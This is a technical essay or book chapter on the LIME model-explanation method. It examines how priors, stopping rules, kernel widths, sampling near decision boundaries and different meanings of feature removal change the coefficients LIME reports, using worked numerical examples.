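### Priors, stopping rules and intervals

Zhao and colleagues reduce the disagreement by adding prior knowledge, which can come from explanations of similar inputs or from another explanation method. BayLIME, their version of LIME, replaces the usual fit with Bayesian regression. For a single feature and a constant weight w, their formula for the new coefficient simplifies to

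(λμ₀ + αwnβ) / (λ + αwn)

where μ₀ is the prior estimate, β is the estimate from the n samples, and α reflects how precisely the samples fit a line. The number λ sets how many samples the prior is worth.

Suppose a prior of 0.30 has the weight of 50 samples, two runs of 100 samples give 0.10 and 0.22, and α and w equal 1. The combined coefficients are then 0.17 and 0.25, so the gap shrinks from 0.12 to 0.08. A prior of −0.30 would shrink the gap by the same amount but pull the coefficients in the opposite direction, so greater agreement between runs is not evidence that the prior is right. Zhao and colleagues report that BayLIME improves significantly on LIME in consistency and fidelity, but the gain in fidelity depends on a good prior.

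S-LIME, by Zhou and colleagues, uses a statistical test to decide when there are enough samples. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene write in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* that it keeps adding samples until the explanation stabilises, which effectively guarantees a chosen level of consistency but requires more computation. The closer the features' coefficients are, the more samples it needs. In the example with 20 patches, a rule that allowed a 1% chance of the wrong order would stop at about 17,000 samples. If the gap between the two coefficients were 0.005 instead of 0.01, it would need about 69,000. Such a rule would never settle an exact tie, so it needs an upper limit on the number of samples.

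Slack and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, attach an uncertainty interval to each coefficient. With 1,000 samples, 95% intervals for the two patches would run from about 0.025 to 0.075 and from 0.015 to 0.065. A reader can see from the large overlap that the order is uncertain. Intervals seem the most useful of the three remedies for someone reading a single explanation, because they show how much noise remains and don't depend on outside knowledge.

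None of the three helps the patients aged 48 and 50. With enough samples, their intervals would be narrow, one around −0.10 and the other around +0.10. BayLIME could bring the two coefficients closer together, but only by pulling both towards the prior.

### Many variants, few comparisons

By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited the original LIME paper. Knab and colleagues searched this literature for proposed improvements and classified 48 techniques by the problem they address and the step of LIME they change. They list 20 under stability, which they define broadly to cover variation caused by repeated runs, small changes to the input, the perturbation process and the model itself. A method can therefore count as improving stability because it reduces sampling noise, even if its explanations still change abruptly at every bin edge. Only nine of the 20 change how LIME forms the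 features.

The survey also gives reasons to be cautious about the published gains. Code was unavailable for about half the techniques, and many papers compared their method only with standard LIME. Those that included another variant often chose S-LIME or BayLIME, because the code for both is public. The papers also use different measures from one another, so nobody can rank the remedies from their reported results.

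Users can measure both kinds of variation. Running LIME several times with new random seeds and the same features shows how much noise remains. Repeating this with another segmentation or a different number of bins shows how much the explanation depends on how the features are defined. If the five highest-weighted patches cover the same part of the picture under three reasonable segmentations, that is better evidence for the explanation than a hundred consistent runs with one segmentation.

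## How the kernel decides what counts as local

A mask's effect on the fit depends on how often LIME draws it, multiplied by the weight the kernel gives it. Drawing a mask twice as often and halving its weight would leave the fit unchanged in the long run. Whether an explanation is local therefore depends on both the sampling and the kernel.

SLDS-LMU's *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood* treats the type of kernel and its width as two separate choices. LIME's default is the exponential kernel from the earlier fit, which the package's code writes as:

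weight = exp(−D² / (2ν²))

D is the distance as before, and ν is the code's kernel width, so σ² = 2ν². For tables, D is the straight-line distance between the two masks, so D² is the number of changed features. Each changed feature multiplies the weight by a = exp(−1/(2ν²)).

### A coefficient that changes sign with the width

This kernel can be applied to the review "not good". Suppose that all four masks are equally frequent and that the fit has an intercept but no penalty. The full review has weight 1, each one-word review has weight a, and the empty review has weight a². (The earlier fit, which gave −0.70 and −0.20, squared the number of removed words, so its weights fell faster.)

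Removing a word multiplies the weight by a whether or not the other word is present. As a result, the coefficient of "good" is the weighted average score with "good" minus the weighted average score without it:

(0.1 + 0.9a)/(1 + a) − (0.4 + 0.5a)/(1 + a) = −0.3 + 0.7a/(1 + a)

The −0.3 is the effect of "good" when "not" is present. When "not" is missing, the effect is 0.7 higher, and reviews without "not" have a/(1 + a) of the total weight. The same calculation for "not" gives −0.8 + 0.7a/(1 + a).

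| Kernel width ν | a | Coefficient of "not" | Coefficient of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | −0.72 | −0.22 |
| 1.06 | 0.64 | −0.53 | −0.03 |
| 1.32 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.47 | +0.03 |
| unlimited | 1 | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The classifier and its four scores are the same in every row, so only the kernel changes the sign of the coefficient of "good". The coefficient of "not" is negative at every width, so it is more trustworthy than the coefficient of "good".

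Users can check this without running f again, because the width affects only the weights. They can refit the surrogate to the scores they already have, using several widths.

### How local the default is

The default kernel width for tabular data is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, according to the copy of LIME's code in Snyk's *How to use lime* and the documentation in Hugging Face's *lime tabular*. For two features, the default is 1.06, the width in the third row of the table.

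With M features, a sample in which all of them have changed has D² = M, so its weight is exp(−M/(2 × 0.5625M)) = exp(−0.89) = 0.41. Because M cancels out, a sample that shares no bin with the explained input still counts 41% as much as an unaltered copy, however many columns the table has.

The sampling also reduces locality, because with four bins a column is three times as likely to change bin as to stay. In a table with ten columns, the kernel multiplies a sample's weight by about 0.91 for each column that changes bin. This raises the weighted share of samples in which a given column keeps its bin from 25% to only 27%.

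This can change the sign of a coefficient. Suppose the four scores for "not good" came from a table with two columns of four bins each, and f depended only on whether each column kept its bin. At the default width, the column corresponding to "good" would get a coefficient of +0.16, compared with −0.03 when all masks are equally frequent. The coefficient would be zero at a width of 0.60 instead of 1.32.

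Garreau and von Luxburg think the default is satisfactory because it grows with the number of columns, as the distances do. They write it as √(0.75M), which is about 15% wider than the width in the code. (For the model that returns 1 in one of 16 cells, their width gives the coefficients of 0.32 and 0.23. The code's width gives 0.34 and 0.22.)

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) argue in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that the default kernel width cannot be truly local because it exceeds 1 for any table with at least two columns. That argument is weak on its own, since distances also grow with the number of columns, but the 41% floor supports their conclusion. The default gives something close to an average over the whole table, which may be useful, but calling it "local" is misleading.

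In tables that mix numerical and categorical columns, someone also has to decide how a change of blood type compares with a change in age. SLDS-LMU describes a distance with a separate setting for the importance of categorical columns. Default LIME counts every change of bin or category as 1, which also sets their relative importance.

### Very narrow kernels and the penalty

As the width shrinks, the coefficients in the two-word example approach the leave-one-out effects of −0.8 and −0.3. Garreau and von Luxburg say instead that the coefficients of tabular LIME approach zero. Their formula, which assumes no penalty, can't imply this in general, because for a linear f it gives a coefficient that doesn't depend on the width. But their experiments used the package's default ridge penalty, which does push the coefficients towards zero.

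A narrow kernel reduces the weight of nearly every sample that contains information about the features, while the ridge penalty stays the same. In the two-word example, with N samples spread evenly over the four masks and a penalty of α = 1, the fit multiplies both coefficients by Na/(Na + 4). For 5,000 samples, this factor is 0.99 at a width of 0.5, 0.30 at 0.25 and 0.005 at 0.2. At a width of 0.2, the coefficient of "not" is −0.004 instead of −0.80, so a reader would conclude that the word is irrelevant.

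*GLIME* attributes the instability of LIME's image explanations to the kernel, which gives almost every random sample a negligible weight. It assumes a width of 0.25, straight-line distance and a kernel without the factor of 2, so removing a single patch reduces a sample's weight to e⁻¹⁶, about one ten-millionth. For an image with 20 patches, only about one random mask in 50,000 removes fewer than two, so most runs contain almost no usable information. In one example, two runs of 16,384 samples produced explanations with a Jaccard similarity below 0.4.

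This diagnosis depends on the distance measure. The package's default for images is cosine distance. With that measure and a width of 0.25, the weight is still 0.99 when one of 20 patches is missing and 0.50 when ten are missing, which is too large for the penalty to dominate. The diagnosis therefore applies when people combine that width with straight-line distance, but it does not explain instability under the package's defaults.

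GLIME fixes this by building the kernel into the sampling. It keeps each feature with probability 1/(1 + a) and weights all samples equally. Each mask's frequency times its weight stays proportional to what it was before, so the coefficients are the same with unlimited samples. With 20 features and a = 0.05, about 75% of GLIME's samples remove at most one feature, compared with 0.002% of samples drawn evenly from all masks. The penalty no longer dominates, because every sample has full weight.

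The remedy fails if the width is too small. With a equal to e⁻¹⁶, GLIME would keep each of the 20 patches with a probability of about 0.9999999. A run of 10,000 samples would then have a 98% chance of containing only unaltered copies of the image. Such runs would give identical results but no information about any patch.

A coefficient can change sign as the kernel goes from very narrow to very wide. Garreau and von Luxburg observed this when explaining a non-linear model trained on wine data. It cannot happen in default LIME when f is linear. Their earlier analysis found widths at which a coefficient is zero, but it covered a simplified LIME that used the same mean and variance for every bin.

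### Other kernels, from leave-one-out effects to Shapley values

Nothing in the regression requires the weights to fall with distance. Covert and colleagues show that, without a penalty, other kernels turn the same fit into several well-known attribution methods:

- If only the full input and the inputs with one feature removed have weight, the coefficients are the leave-one-out effects.
- If only the empty input and the inputs with one feature kept have weight, each coefficient is the change in score when that feature is added to an empty input.
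- If all masks have the same weight, the coefficients are Banzhaf values, which game theorists developed to measure power in voting.
- If the weights follow the Shapley kernel, the coefficients are Shapley values.

For M features, of which the mask keeps k, the Shapley kernel is

π(k) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M. This means that the surrogate has to match f exactly for the empty and the full input, so the coefficients always add up to the difference between those two scores.

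KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression to a sample of masks, weighted by the Shapley kernel. The kernel's weights have little to do with closeness to the explained input. With 20 features, a mask that keeps only one feature has the same weight, 0.05, as a mask that removes only one. A mask that keeps ten features has a weight of about one millionth.

KernelSHAP also doesn't sort values into bins. For a linear f, its coefficient for a feature is f's own coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. In the linear risk score example, if the average age is 49.5, the coefficient for age is −0.015 for the patient aged 48 and +0.005 for the patient aged 50. Default LIME gave −0.10 and +0.10.

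Banzhaf and Shapley values are both averages of a feature's effect over subsets of the other features. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight, then divides that weight equally among the subsets of that size. The two values are identical when there are only two features, but can differ when there are three or more.

Suppose that f returns 1 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature changes the score only when the other two are already present. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to the four subsets of the other two features, and only one of them contains both, so it is 1/4. The Shapley value gives equal weight to the three subset sizes (zero, one and two), and the only subset of size two contains both, so it is 1/3. The three Shapley values add up to 1, the full change in score, while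 the Banzhaf values add up to 3/4.

This gap grows with the number of features. In the earlier example of a bright shape across four patches, the coefficients of 0.125 were Banzhaf values and added up to only 0.5. Each patch's Shapley value would be 0.25, and the Shapley values would add up to 1 however many patches the shape crossed.

Banzhaf values have a different advantage. When two features are merged, the new feature's value is the sum of their values. If two of the four patches become one, its Banzhaf value is 0.25, the sum of the two old values. Its Shapley value is 1/3, although the two old values add up to 1/2. Covert and colleagues argue that the Shapley value gives the most complete explanation, but they grant that which property is better may depend on the use. The Shapley value seems the better choice for someone who wants to account for the whole score, while the Banzhaf value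 is more convenient for someone who expects to regroup the features later.

LIME's exponential kernel belongs to the same family when all masks are equally frequent and D² is the number of removed features. Each coefficient is then the feature's average effect when each of the other features is present with probability 1/(1 + a). A narrow kernel therefore gives leave-one-out effects, and a very wide one gives Banzhaf values.

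Some kernels don't yield an average of this sort, and some even assign nonzero coefficients to features that f ignores. Suppose f returns 1 if two particular words are present and 0 otherwise, ignoring a third word. Continuing the pattern of the earlier "not good" fit gives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/16 and 1/512 for zero, one, two and three missing words. With these weights, the third word gets a coefficient of −0.016.

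### Whether any kernel is best

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju argued in 2022 that no kernel is best for all purposes. We can test this directly on the two-word review by calculating how far each surrogate is from f on all four masks.

| Kernel | "not" | "good" | Error on "not good" | Error on "good" | Error on "not" | Error on empty review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.80 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
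| Exponential, width 1.06 | −0.53 | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Equal weights (Banzhaf) | −0.45 | +0.05 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Shapley | −0.45 | +0.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Adding to an empty input | −0.10 | +0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors in each row add up to 0.70, apart from rounding. This is the difference between the two effects of "good", which no additive surrogate can reproduce. Changing the kernel only changes how this total is divided among the masks.

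The claim therefore holds here. Someone who wants to know what happens if they delete one word should use the leave-one-out kernel, which is exact for that purpose but badly wrong for the empty review. Someone who wants the smallest total squared error over all masks should use equal weights. But the choice of kernel matters here only because the words interact. If each word's effect did not depend on the other, every kernel in the table would give the same coefficients and no errors.

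OptiLIME automatically searches for the width that gives the most stable explanation while still reaching a level of fidelity the user has set. This makes the trade-off between stability and fidelity explicit, but fidelity at different widths is hard to compare. In the two-word example, as the width shrinks, the weighted R² rises from 0.63 with equal weights to almost 1, while the error on the empty review grows from 0.175 to 0.70.

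### Local fits as smoothed gradients

Garreau and von Luxburg report that Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found LIME's explanations to be close to those of gradient-based methods when LIME runs without bins. *GLIME* shows that if the perturbed samples are the input plus normally distributed noise, all with equal weight, the fitted coefficients exactly equal those of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient of f over noisy copies of the input. As the noise shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient at the input.

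The amount of noise now plays the role of the kernel width. Suppose a lender's model returns 1 (approve) for incomes of at least 40,000 and 0 (reject) below that, and an applicant earns 38,000. The gradient at 38,000 is zero, because a slightly higher income would not change the decision. The fitted coefficient depends on the noise:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Coefficient per 1,000 of income |
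|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0003 |
| 2,000 | 0.12 |
| 8,000 | 0.05 |

With little noise, almost no sample reaches the threshold, so income appears not to matter. With a lot of noise, many samples lie far from the threshold on either side, where income makes no difference, so the slope flattens. The coefficient is largest when the standard deviation equals the applicant's distance from the threshold, but an applicant who earns 30,000 would need a different setting.

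### Near the input or near the decision boundary

The natural remedy for this applicant is to sample around 40,000 instead of 38,000. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) propose this for classifiers in general in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. They think the surrogate should approximate the nearest part of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Samples around the explained input may all belong to one class. Samples from the whole table make the surrogate follow the boundary's overall shape, so features that matter everywhere can hide features that matter only near the explained input.

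They illustrated this with a random forest that separates two interlocking crescents of points. LIME produced lines with similar slopes for three points in different parts of the plot, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point.

Their method searches in a growing sphere around the input until it finds a point that f assigns to the other class. It then draws samples evenly from a ball around that point and fits the surrogate to their classes. They compared this method with default LIME and with a version of LIME whose kernel width they tuned for each dataset, measuring each surrogate's AUC in a small ball around the explained input. AUC is the chance that the surrogate ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

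| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Samples around the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width was nearly enough on the artificial half-moons, but it gained at most 0.03 on the four real datasets. Moving the centre of the samples gained much more. This is good evidence that a single width for a whole dataset can't replace a search for the boundary. However, the measure covers only how well the surrogate separates the classes, which is what the boundary method is built to do, and not whether the surrogate predicts f's probabilities.

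*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) brackets the boundary from both sides. It starts with 150 slightly noisy copies of the input. For each copy, an adversarial attack searches for a very small change that makes f switch class. A second attack starts from the result and searches for a small change that switches the class back. This gives 150 pairs of points close to the boundary, with the two points in each pair on opposite sides, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to them.

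In tests on six datasets and three types of neural network, ABLE's highest-fidelity variant had an average R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. The comparison favors ABLE because Khadka and colleagues measured each method's fidelity on its own kind of samples. ABLE had to match f only within a small radius of the input, while LIME had to match it over a much wider area, which is usually harder for a linear model.

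The stability test is fairer because it measures, for every method, whether the top five features stay the same when the input changes slightly. The average Jaccard similarity in this test was 0.90 to 0.93 for ABLE's four variants, 0.90 for GLIME and 0.88 for LIME.

Three of the four variants also need the gradient of f, so they don't work when only the model's outputs are available. The fourth needs only those outputs, but it had the lowest fidelity of the four (0.831), was no more stable than GLIME, and took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

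Shrestha and colleagues' method, HF-LIME, draws samples directly from a ball around the input, whose size depends on the kernel width. It replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a spline model, which joins straight pieces that can have different slopes. Across five datasets, three classifiers and six kernel widths, its average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's.

Much of this gain seems to come from the sampling. LEMON, an earlier method that samples from the same kind of ball but keeps a linear surrogate, reduced the error by 47%. The test samples also came from such a ball, which favours HF-LIME and LEMON over LIME, because LIME draws samples from the whole table.

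The HF-LIME experiments also show that a narrower kernel does not always reduce the surrogate's error. For a naive Bayes classifier on the Liver dataset, LIME's error was 0.449 at a width of 0.3 and 0.023 at a width of 4. A small error with a narrow kernel may only mean that f hardly changes near the input. Around the applicant who earns 38,000, a surrogate that always returns 0 has no error for incomes between 37,000 and 39,000, but it does not explain why the applicant was rejected.

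Samples centred on the input are better for learning how the score responds to small changes, while samples centred on the decision boundary are better for learning what separates this applicant from the opposite decision. If f predicts a quantity such as a house price, there is no boundary, so the samples can only be centred on the input.

A difficulty with the boundary approach is that the nearest part of the boundary depends on how distances are measured. Suppose the lender also rejects anyone with three or more missed payments, and an applicant with an income of 60,000 and no missed payments is approved. ABLE's experiments measure each column in standard deviations. If these are 10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments, the income threshold is 2 standard deviations away and the missed-payments threshold is 3 away, so the explanation will be about income. If the standard deviation of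 income is instead 5,000, the income threshold is 4 away, and the explanation for the same model and applicant will be about missed payments.

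## Removed, absent and missing features

A zero in a mask marks a feature as removed, but "removed" can mean at least four things, and each can give a different score. Suppose a model estimates the probability of flu, and its training data includes 1,000 patients with sneezing and a headache. Of these patients, 400 have "yes" recorded for fatigue, and 80% of them had flu. Another 400 have "no", and 40% of them had flu. The remaining 200 have a blank because nurses skipped the question when patients were too ill to answer, and 90% of them had flu. The model's estimates match these proportions exactly.

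The patient whose prediction we are explaining has sneezing and a headache, with fatigue recorded as "no", so the score is 0.40. In the table, S is the set of features kept (sneezing and headache), and x_S is their values.

| What the zero means | Formula | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence: the patient has no fatigue, and the model receives this fact | f(x_S, "no") | Does the model receive an entry for "not there"? | 0.40 |
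| Removal: the model doesn't receive the value | F(x_S) | Does the score stay the same whatever the patient's real value is? | 0.60 |
| Gap: the record has a blank, and the model receives the blank | f(x_S, blank) | Can the model tell this record from a complete one? | 0.90 |
| The feature never existed | f_S(x_S) | Does someone have to train a new model? | 0.66 |

To remove the feature, F averages the scores for "yes" and "no", which are equally common. The retrained model f_S returns 0.66 because 660 of the 1,000 patients, including those with blanks, had flu.

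The differences between removal, gaps and retraining depend on why the entries are blank. If nurses had skipped the question at random, 60% of the patients with blanks would have had flu, and all three would give 0.60, while absence would still give 0.40.

The formula alone doesn't always show which meaning applies. Covert and colleagues point out that the effect of replacing a feature with zero depends on how the model was trained. The model treats zero as a measurement if it was an ordinary value in training, but learns to treat it as a missing value if the developers used zero to mark features they blanked out during training.

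### "No fatigue" as evidence against flu

The opening figure of Ribeiro and colleagues' "Why Should I Trust You?" shows a flu prediction like this one, with sneezing and headache as reasons for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A zero in the surrogate's input can't mean that the symptom is absent here, because removing "no fatigue" would then leave fatigue at "no", and the coefficient would be zero.

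The effect is negative under the other three meanings, but its size varies. "No fatigue" lowers the score by 0.20 compared with removal, 0.26 compared with the retrained model and 0.50 compared with a blank.

Default tabular LIME produces a different result again. If the fatigue column contains only "yes" and "no", every perturbed sample with a zero for fatigue has "yes" in that column. "Removed" then means that the patient is tired, and the coefficient is 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40, ignoring the other columns.

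This is twice the removal effect, and the ratio can be much larger. If a share p of patients have the same value as the explained patient, LIME's comparison is 1/(1 − p) times the effect of averaging over all patients' values. For example, if 95% of patients have "no" under a rare allergy, the ratio is 20, so a removal effect of −0.01 becomes a coefficient of −0.20. Common values therefore look more important in tabular LIME than they would under removal, which can change the ranking of the columns.

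### A test for removal

Most models need a value for every feature, so nobody can remove one just by leaving it out. Covert and colleagues therefore define a subset function F, which takes an input x and a set S of features to keep. It has to satisfy an invariance condition:

F(x, S) = F(x′, S) whenever x and x′ have the same values for the features in S

In the flu example, two patients who differ only in fatigue must get the same score when fatigue is removed. If F also equals f when all features are kept, Covert and colleagues call F a subset extension of f.

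Blurring part of an image fails this condition. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Suppose two photographs differ only in one large patch, which is white in one and black in the other. After blurring, the middle of the patch keeps its color in both photographs, so the classifier's score can still depend on the patch's color. Covert and colleagues note that blurring fails to remove large objects such as mountains.

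Tabular LIME fails too, because it draws the replacement from the bins that don't contain the original value. In the earlier example of a risk score that rises by 0.01 per year of age, the replacement ages average 47 for a patient aged 52 and 57 for a patient aged 30. If the two patients are otherwise identical, the younger one's risk score after the "removal" is 0.10 higher on average, so the original age still affects the output, but in the opposite direction.

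Passing the test is necessary for removal, but it isn't enough. It ensures that the old value has no influence, but the replacement may not be neutral. Painting a pixel black passes, because the result is the same whatever colour the pixel had before. If the pixel was already black, nothing has changed, and if it was white, the classifier now receives a black pixel. All four formulas in the flu table also pass, since none of them uses the patient's own entry for fatigue.

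*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes subset functions as simulating "partial inputs or missing data". The two are the same only when the fact that a value is missing carries no information. For the flu patient, a partial input gives 0.60 and a blank gives 0.90.

### The gap at the top of a handwritten 4

Many people write a 4 that is open at the top. A horizontal line across the opening would turn it into a 9, so a classifier may return "4" partly because the background pixels there are black. If LIME paints removed patches black, it can't detect this, because removing the opening changes nothing. If it paints them grey, the grey may close part of the opening and lower the score for "4". The patch would then get a positive coefficient, but only because grey looks like ink.

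*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) searches for such gaps directly. It borrows the term "pertinent negative" from medicine, where it means something whose absence is necessary for the diagnosis. Cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia. If the patient has no sputum or chills, the doctor will probably diagnose flu, so sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features whose presence is sufficient for the classification.

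To find a pertinent negative, their method looks for a small addition δ to the image x that makes the classifier choose another class. It minimises

c · max(A − B, −κ) + β Σ|δᵢ| + Σ δᵢ² + γR

Here A is the score of the original class for the altered image x + δ, and B is the highest score of any other class. The first term gets smaller until another class leads by κ. The next two terms keep the addition δ small and limit it to few pixels. R measures how unlike a normal image the result is, and c, β and γ set the balance between the terms. The addition can only put ink on the background. For a pertinent positive, the method instead looks for a small part of the digit that still gets the same class when everything else is black.

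The search needs the gradient of the network's scores, while LIME needs only the model's outputs. The search is also slow. Dhurandhar and colleagues ran nine searches of 1,000 steps each.

A pertinent negative, such as the missing line at the top of the 4, supports the prediction, while a feature with a negative coefficient, such as "no fatigue" in the flu figure, counts against it. Someone who asks why the classifier chose "4" will usually want to know about the missing line.

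Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested the method on a network that sorts a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk. In one medium-risk case, the pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on a list of forbidden parties, and an expert agreed that an invoice from a listed vendor would have been blocked. Experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives across 45 invoices, an encouraging result from a small sample.

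The comparison with LIME is less informative, because experts accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 86.6% of LIME's positive features, a difference of fewer than two invoices. Dhurandhar and colleagues also report that adding the pertinent negatives changed the class every time, but the search selects only additions that change it.

*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, which is a small change to the input that would alter the prediction. Pertinent negatives therefore share a weakness with samples around the nearest decision boundary, because both depend on the distance measure. The method moved the medium-risk invoice towards high risk rather than low because that took a smaller change. It also gives only one nearby alternative and doesn't measure how much each missing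 feature matters.

### Black pixels and absent concepts

The method needs a pixel value that represents the absence of a feature. On handwritten digits, black works well because it is the background. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest the most prominent pixel value, such as the median. In *What is Missing?* (2026), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues object that black pixels can have meaning in natural images, so it is unclear whether a model is responding to black or to the absence of something. The same objection applies to the median. In a photograph of a ship at sea, the most prominent colour may be blue, so painting over the ship in that colour adds more sea to the image.

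Hesse and colleagues avoid choosing such a value by defining absence in terms of a concept, such as a dog's snout. A unit in a neural network encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation (the number it outputs).

They tested this on networks trained to classify photographs. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 images with the highest activations and pasted a small patch into a corner. In the network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 with no patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it had produced a very low activation. The random patch served as a control, and its small effect shows that disturbing the picture accounts for only a small part of the drop. The effect was also strong in a second network, ResNet-50. In a third, ViT-B/16, the average fell only from −0.14 to −0.24, and random patches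 caused nearly half of that drop.

### A word with no place in the mask

LIME's masks have entries only for words in the explained input. The classifier from the earlier example scores the one-word review "good" at 0.9 and the empty review at 0.5, so LIME fits an intercept of 0.5 and a coefficient of +0.4 for "good". Adding "not" would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.1. The absence of "not" therefore raises the score by 0.8, twice as much as the presence of "good", but the explanation omits it. Every perturbed sample lacks "not", so the fit can't separate the effect of that absence from the intercept.

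Testing every word that could be added at one position would take 50,000 runs with a vocabulary of 50,000. Hesse and colleagues propose the simpler method of explaining the same class on inputs from other classes. For example, explaining the "positive" score of the review "not good" gives "not" a coefficient of −0.70. A reader who compares this with the explanation for "good" can see that the "positive" score of "good" depends on "not" being missing. The method works only if one of the chosen inputs contains the relevant word.

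Hesse and colleagues showed why this matters in an experiment with images of skin lesions. They put a colourful patch in every benign training image and in no malignant one. A common remedy for such a bias is to penalise the model during training when the patch contributes to the "benign" score. The researchers also penalised the model when the patch in a benign image affected the "malignant" score.

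| Training | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches only on malignant images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty for the "benign" score | 77% | 41% |
| Penalties for both scores | 81% | 59% |

With only the usual penalty, the model still used the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Explaining the "malignant" score of a malignant image would not have revealed this, because the image contains no patch to highlight.

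With the two penalties together, accuracy on malignant images still falls from 88% to 43% when they contain a patch, so much of the bias seems to remain. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the penalties remove the bias, because accuracy on images without patches matches that of a model trained on unbiased data.

### A laboratory test that nobody ordered

Suppose doctors order a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart, only for patients who worry them. If the result is negative, the feature is absent. If a result exists but someone hides it from the model, the feature is removed. If nobody ordered the test, the feature is missing, which is reassuring because the doctors saw no reason to worry. A model trained on such records may predict a low risk for patients whose result is missing.

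Standard LIME can't handle missing values, so users usually fill them with estimates first (imputation). Here, the average result comes only from patients who worried their doctors, so filling the gap with it makes this patient look more like those patients. LIME then explains the filled-in record, which differs from the one the model received.

*Handling Missing Values in Local Post-hoc Explainability*, by Cinquini, Giannotti and colleagues, presents LIMEMV, a version of LIME for models that accept missing values. When the explained record has a missing value, LIMEMV leaves it missing in some perturbed samples and fills it with plausible values in others. The proportion left missing follows the share of missing values in the training data. The surrogate is a decision tree that accepts missing values, and its importance scores can include the feature whose value is missing.

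Cinquini and colleagues deleted values at random from seven complete datasets and compared the explanations with and without the gaps, treating similar explanations as a success. The results were mixed, with LIMEMV achieving the highest similarity on three of the seven datasets. On the Adult dataset, the better version of LIMEMV reached a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.47 for the best combination of imputation and standard LIME. On FICO, it reached 0.49, compared with 0.73. LIMEMV also took nearly 9 seconds per explanation on Adult, while standard LIME took about 0.05 seconds.

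These experiments don't show whether LIMEMV can explain the troponin case. Statisticians call gaps "missing completely at random" when they don't depend on any data, "missing at random" when they depend only on recorded values, and "missing not at random" when they depend on the missing value itself. Cinquini and colleagues tested only gaps that were completely random, which contain no information about the patient and so should change an explanation little. But if the model treats a missing test as a good sign, a correct explanation should reflect that, and would therefore score lower on the similarity measure. The researchers also trained a separate model on the data with gaps, so some of the differences between explanations may reflect real differences between the models.

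### The method of difference

Covert and colleagues defend removal with an argument from philosophy and psychology, which has four steps:

1. Explaining a prediction means finding out what caused the model to return this score.
2. To find out whether something caused an outcome, compare two cases that are alike except that one has it and the other doesn't.
3. Running the model with and without a feature, while keeping everything else the same, gives two such cases.
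4. The difference between the two scores is therefore the feature's causal influence on the prediction.

These are causes of the model's score, not of the illness. "No fatigue" can lower a model's flu score even if fatigue has nothing to do with flu. The second step is John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", one of his five methods for inferring causes. Psychologists call the corresponding way of thinking a subtractive counterfactual, in which people imagine that an event had not happened and ask whether the outcome would have been different.

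In one respect, this method works better for models than for past events such as car crashes, which nobody can rerun with one detail changed. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a prediction thousands of times, changing one feature and keeping the others exactly the same.

However, the third step assumes that the model can run without the feature. An event can fail to happen without anything taking its place, but the flu model needs some entry for "fatigue", whether that is "yes", "no" or a blank. The experiment therefore replaces one value with another, and the change in score may come from the new value as much as from the loss of the old one.

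A feature can sometimes be removed without a replacement. Many text classifiers accept reviews of any length, so deleting "not" from "not good" leaves "good", which is a complete input. But the deletion also moves "good" to a new position, which can affect the output of a model that uses word order. Retraining without the feature also avoids a replacement, but the two scores then come from different models, so the missing feature is no longer the only difference between the cases.

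Covert and colleagues note that it is unclear how to remove a feature, and look to psychology for guidance. According to Kahneman and Miller's Norm theory, people judge what is normal by recalling and imagining similar cases in which some features stay fixed and others vary. This resembles averaging the model's output over possible values of the removed feature. The theory doesn't determine which values to include, because people with different experiences have different ideas of what is normal.

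For that choice, Covert and colleagues turn to Kahneman and Tversky's study of how people imagine undoing a bad outcome. People tended to replace a surprising detail with a more likely one, a tendency known as the downhill rule. Covert and colleagues take this as support for conditional averaging, which gives more weight to values that are likely given the features kept.

This seems a weak reason to prefer one way of removing features. The study describes people's biases when they imagine alternatives, so it may show which explanations they will find natural, but it can't show whether those explanations describe the model correctly.

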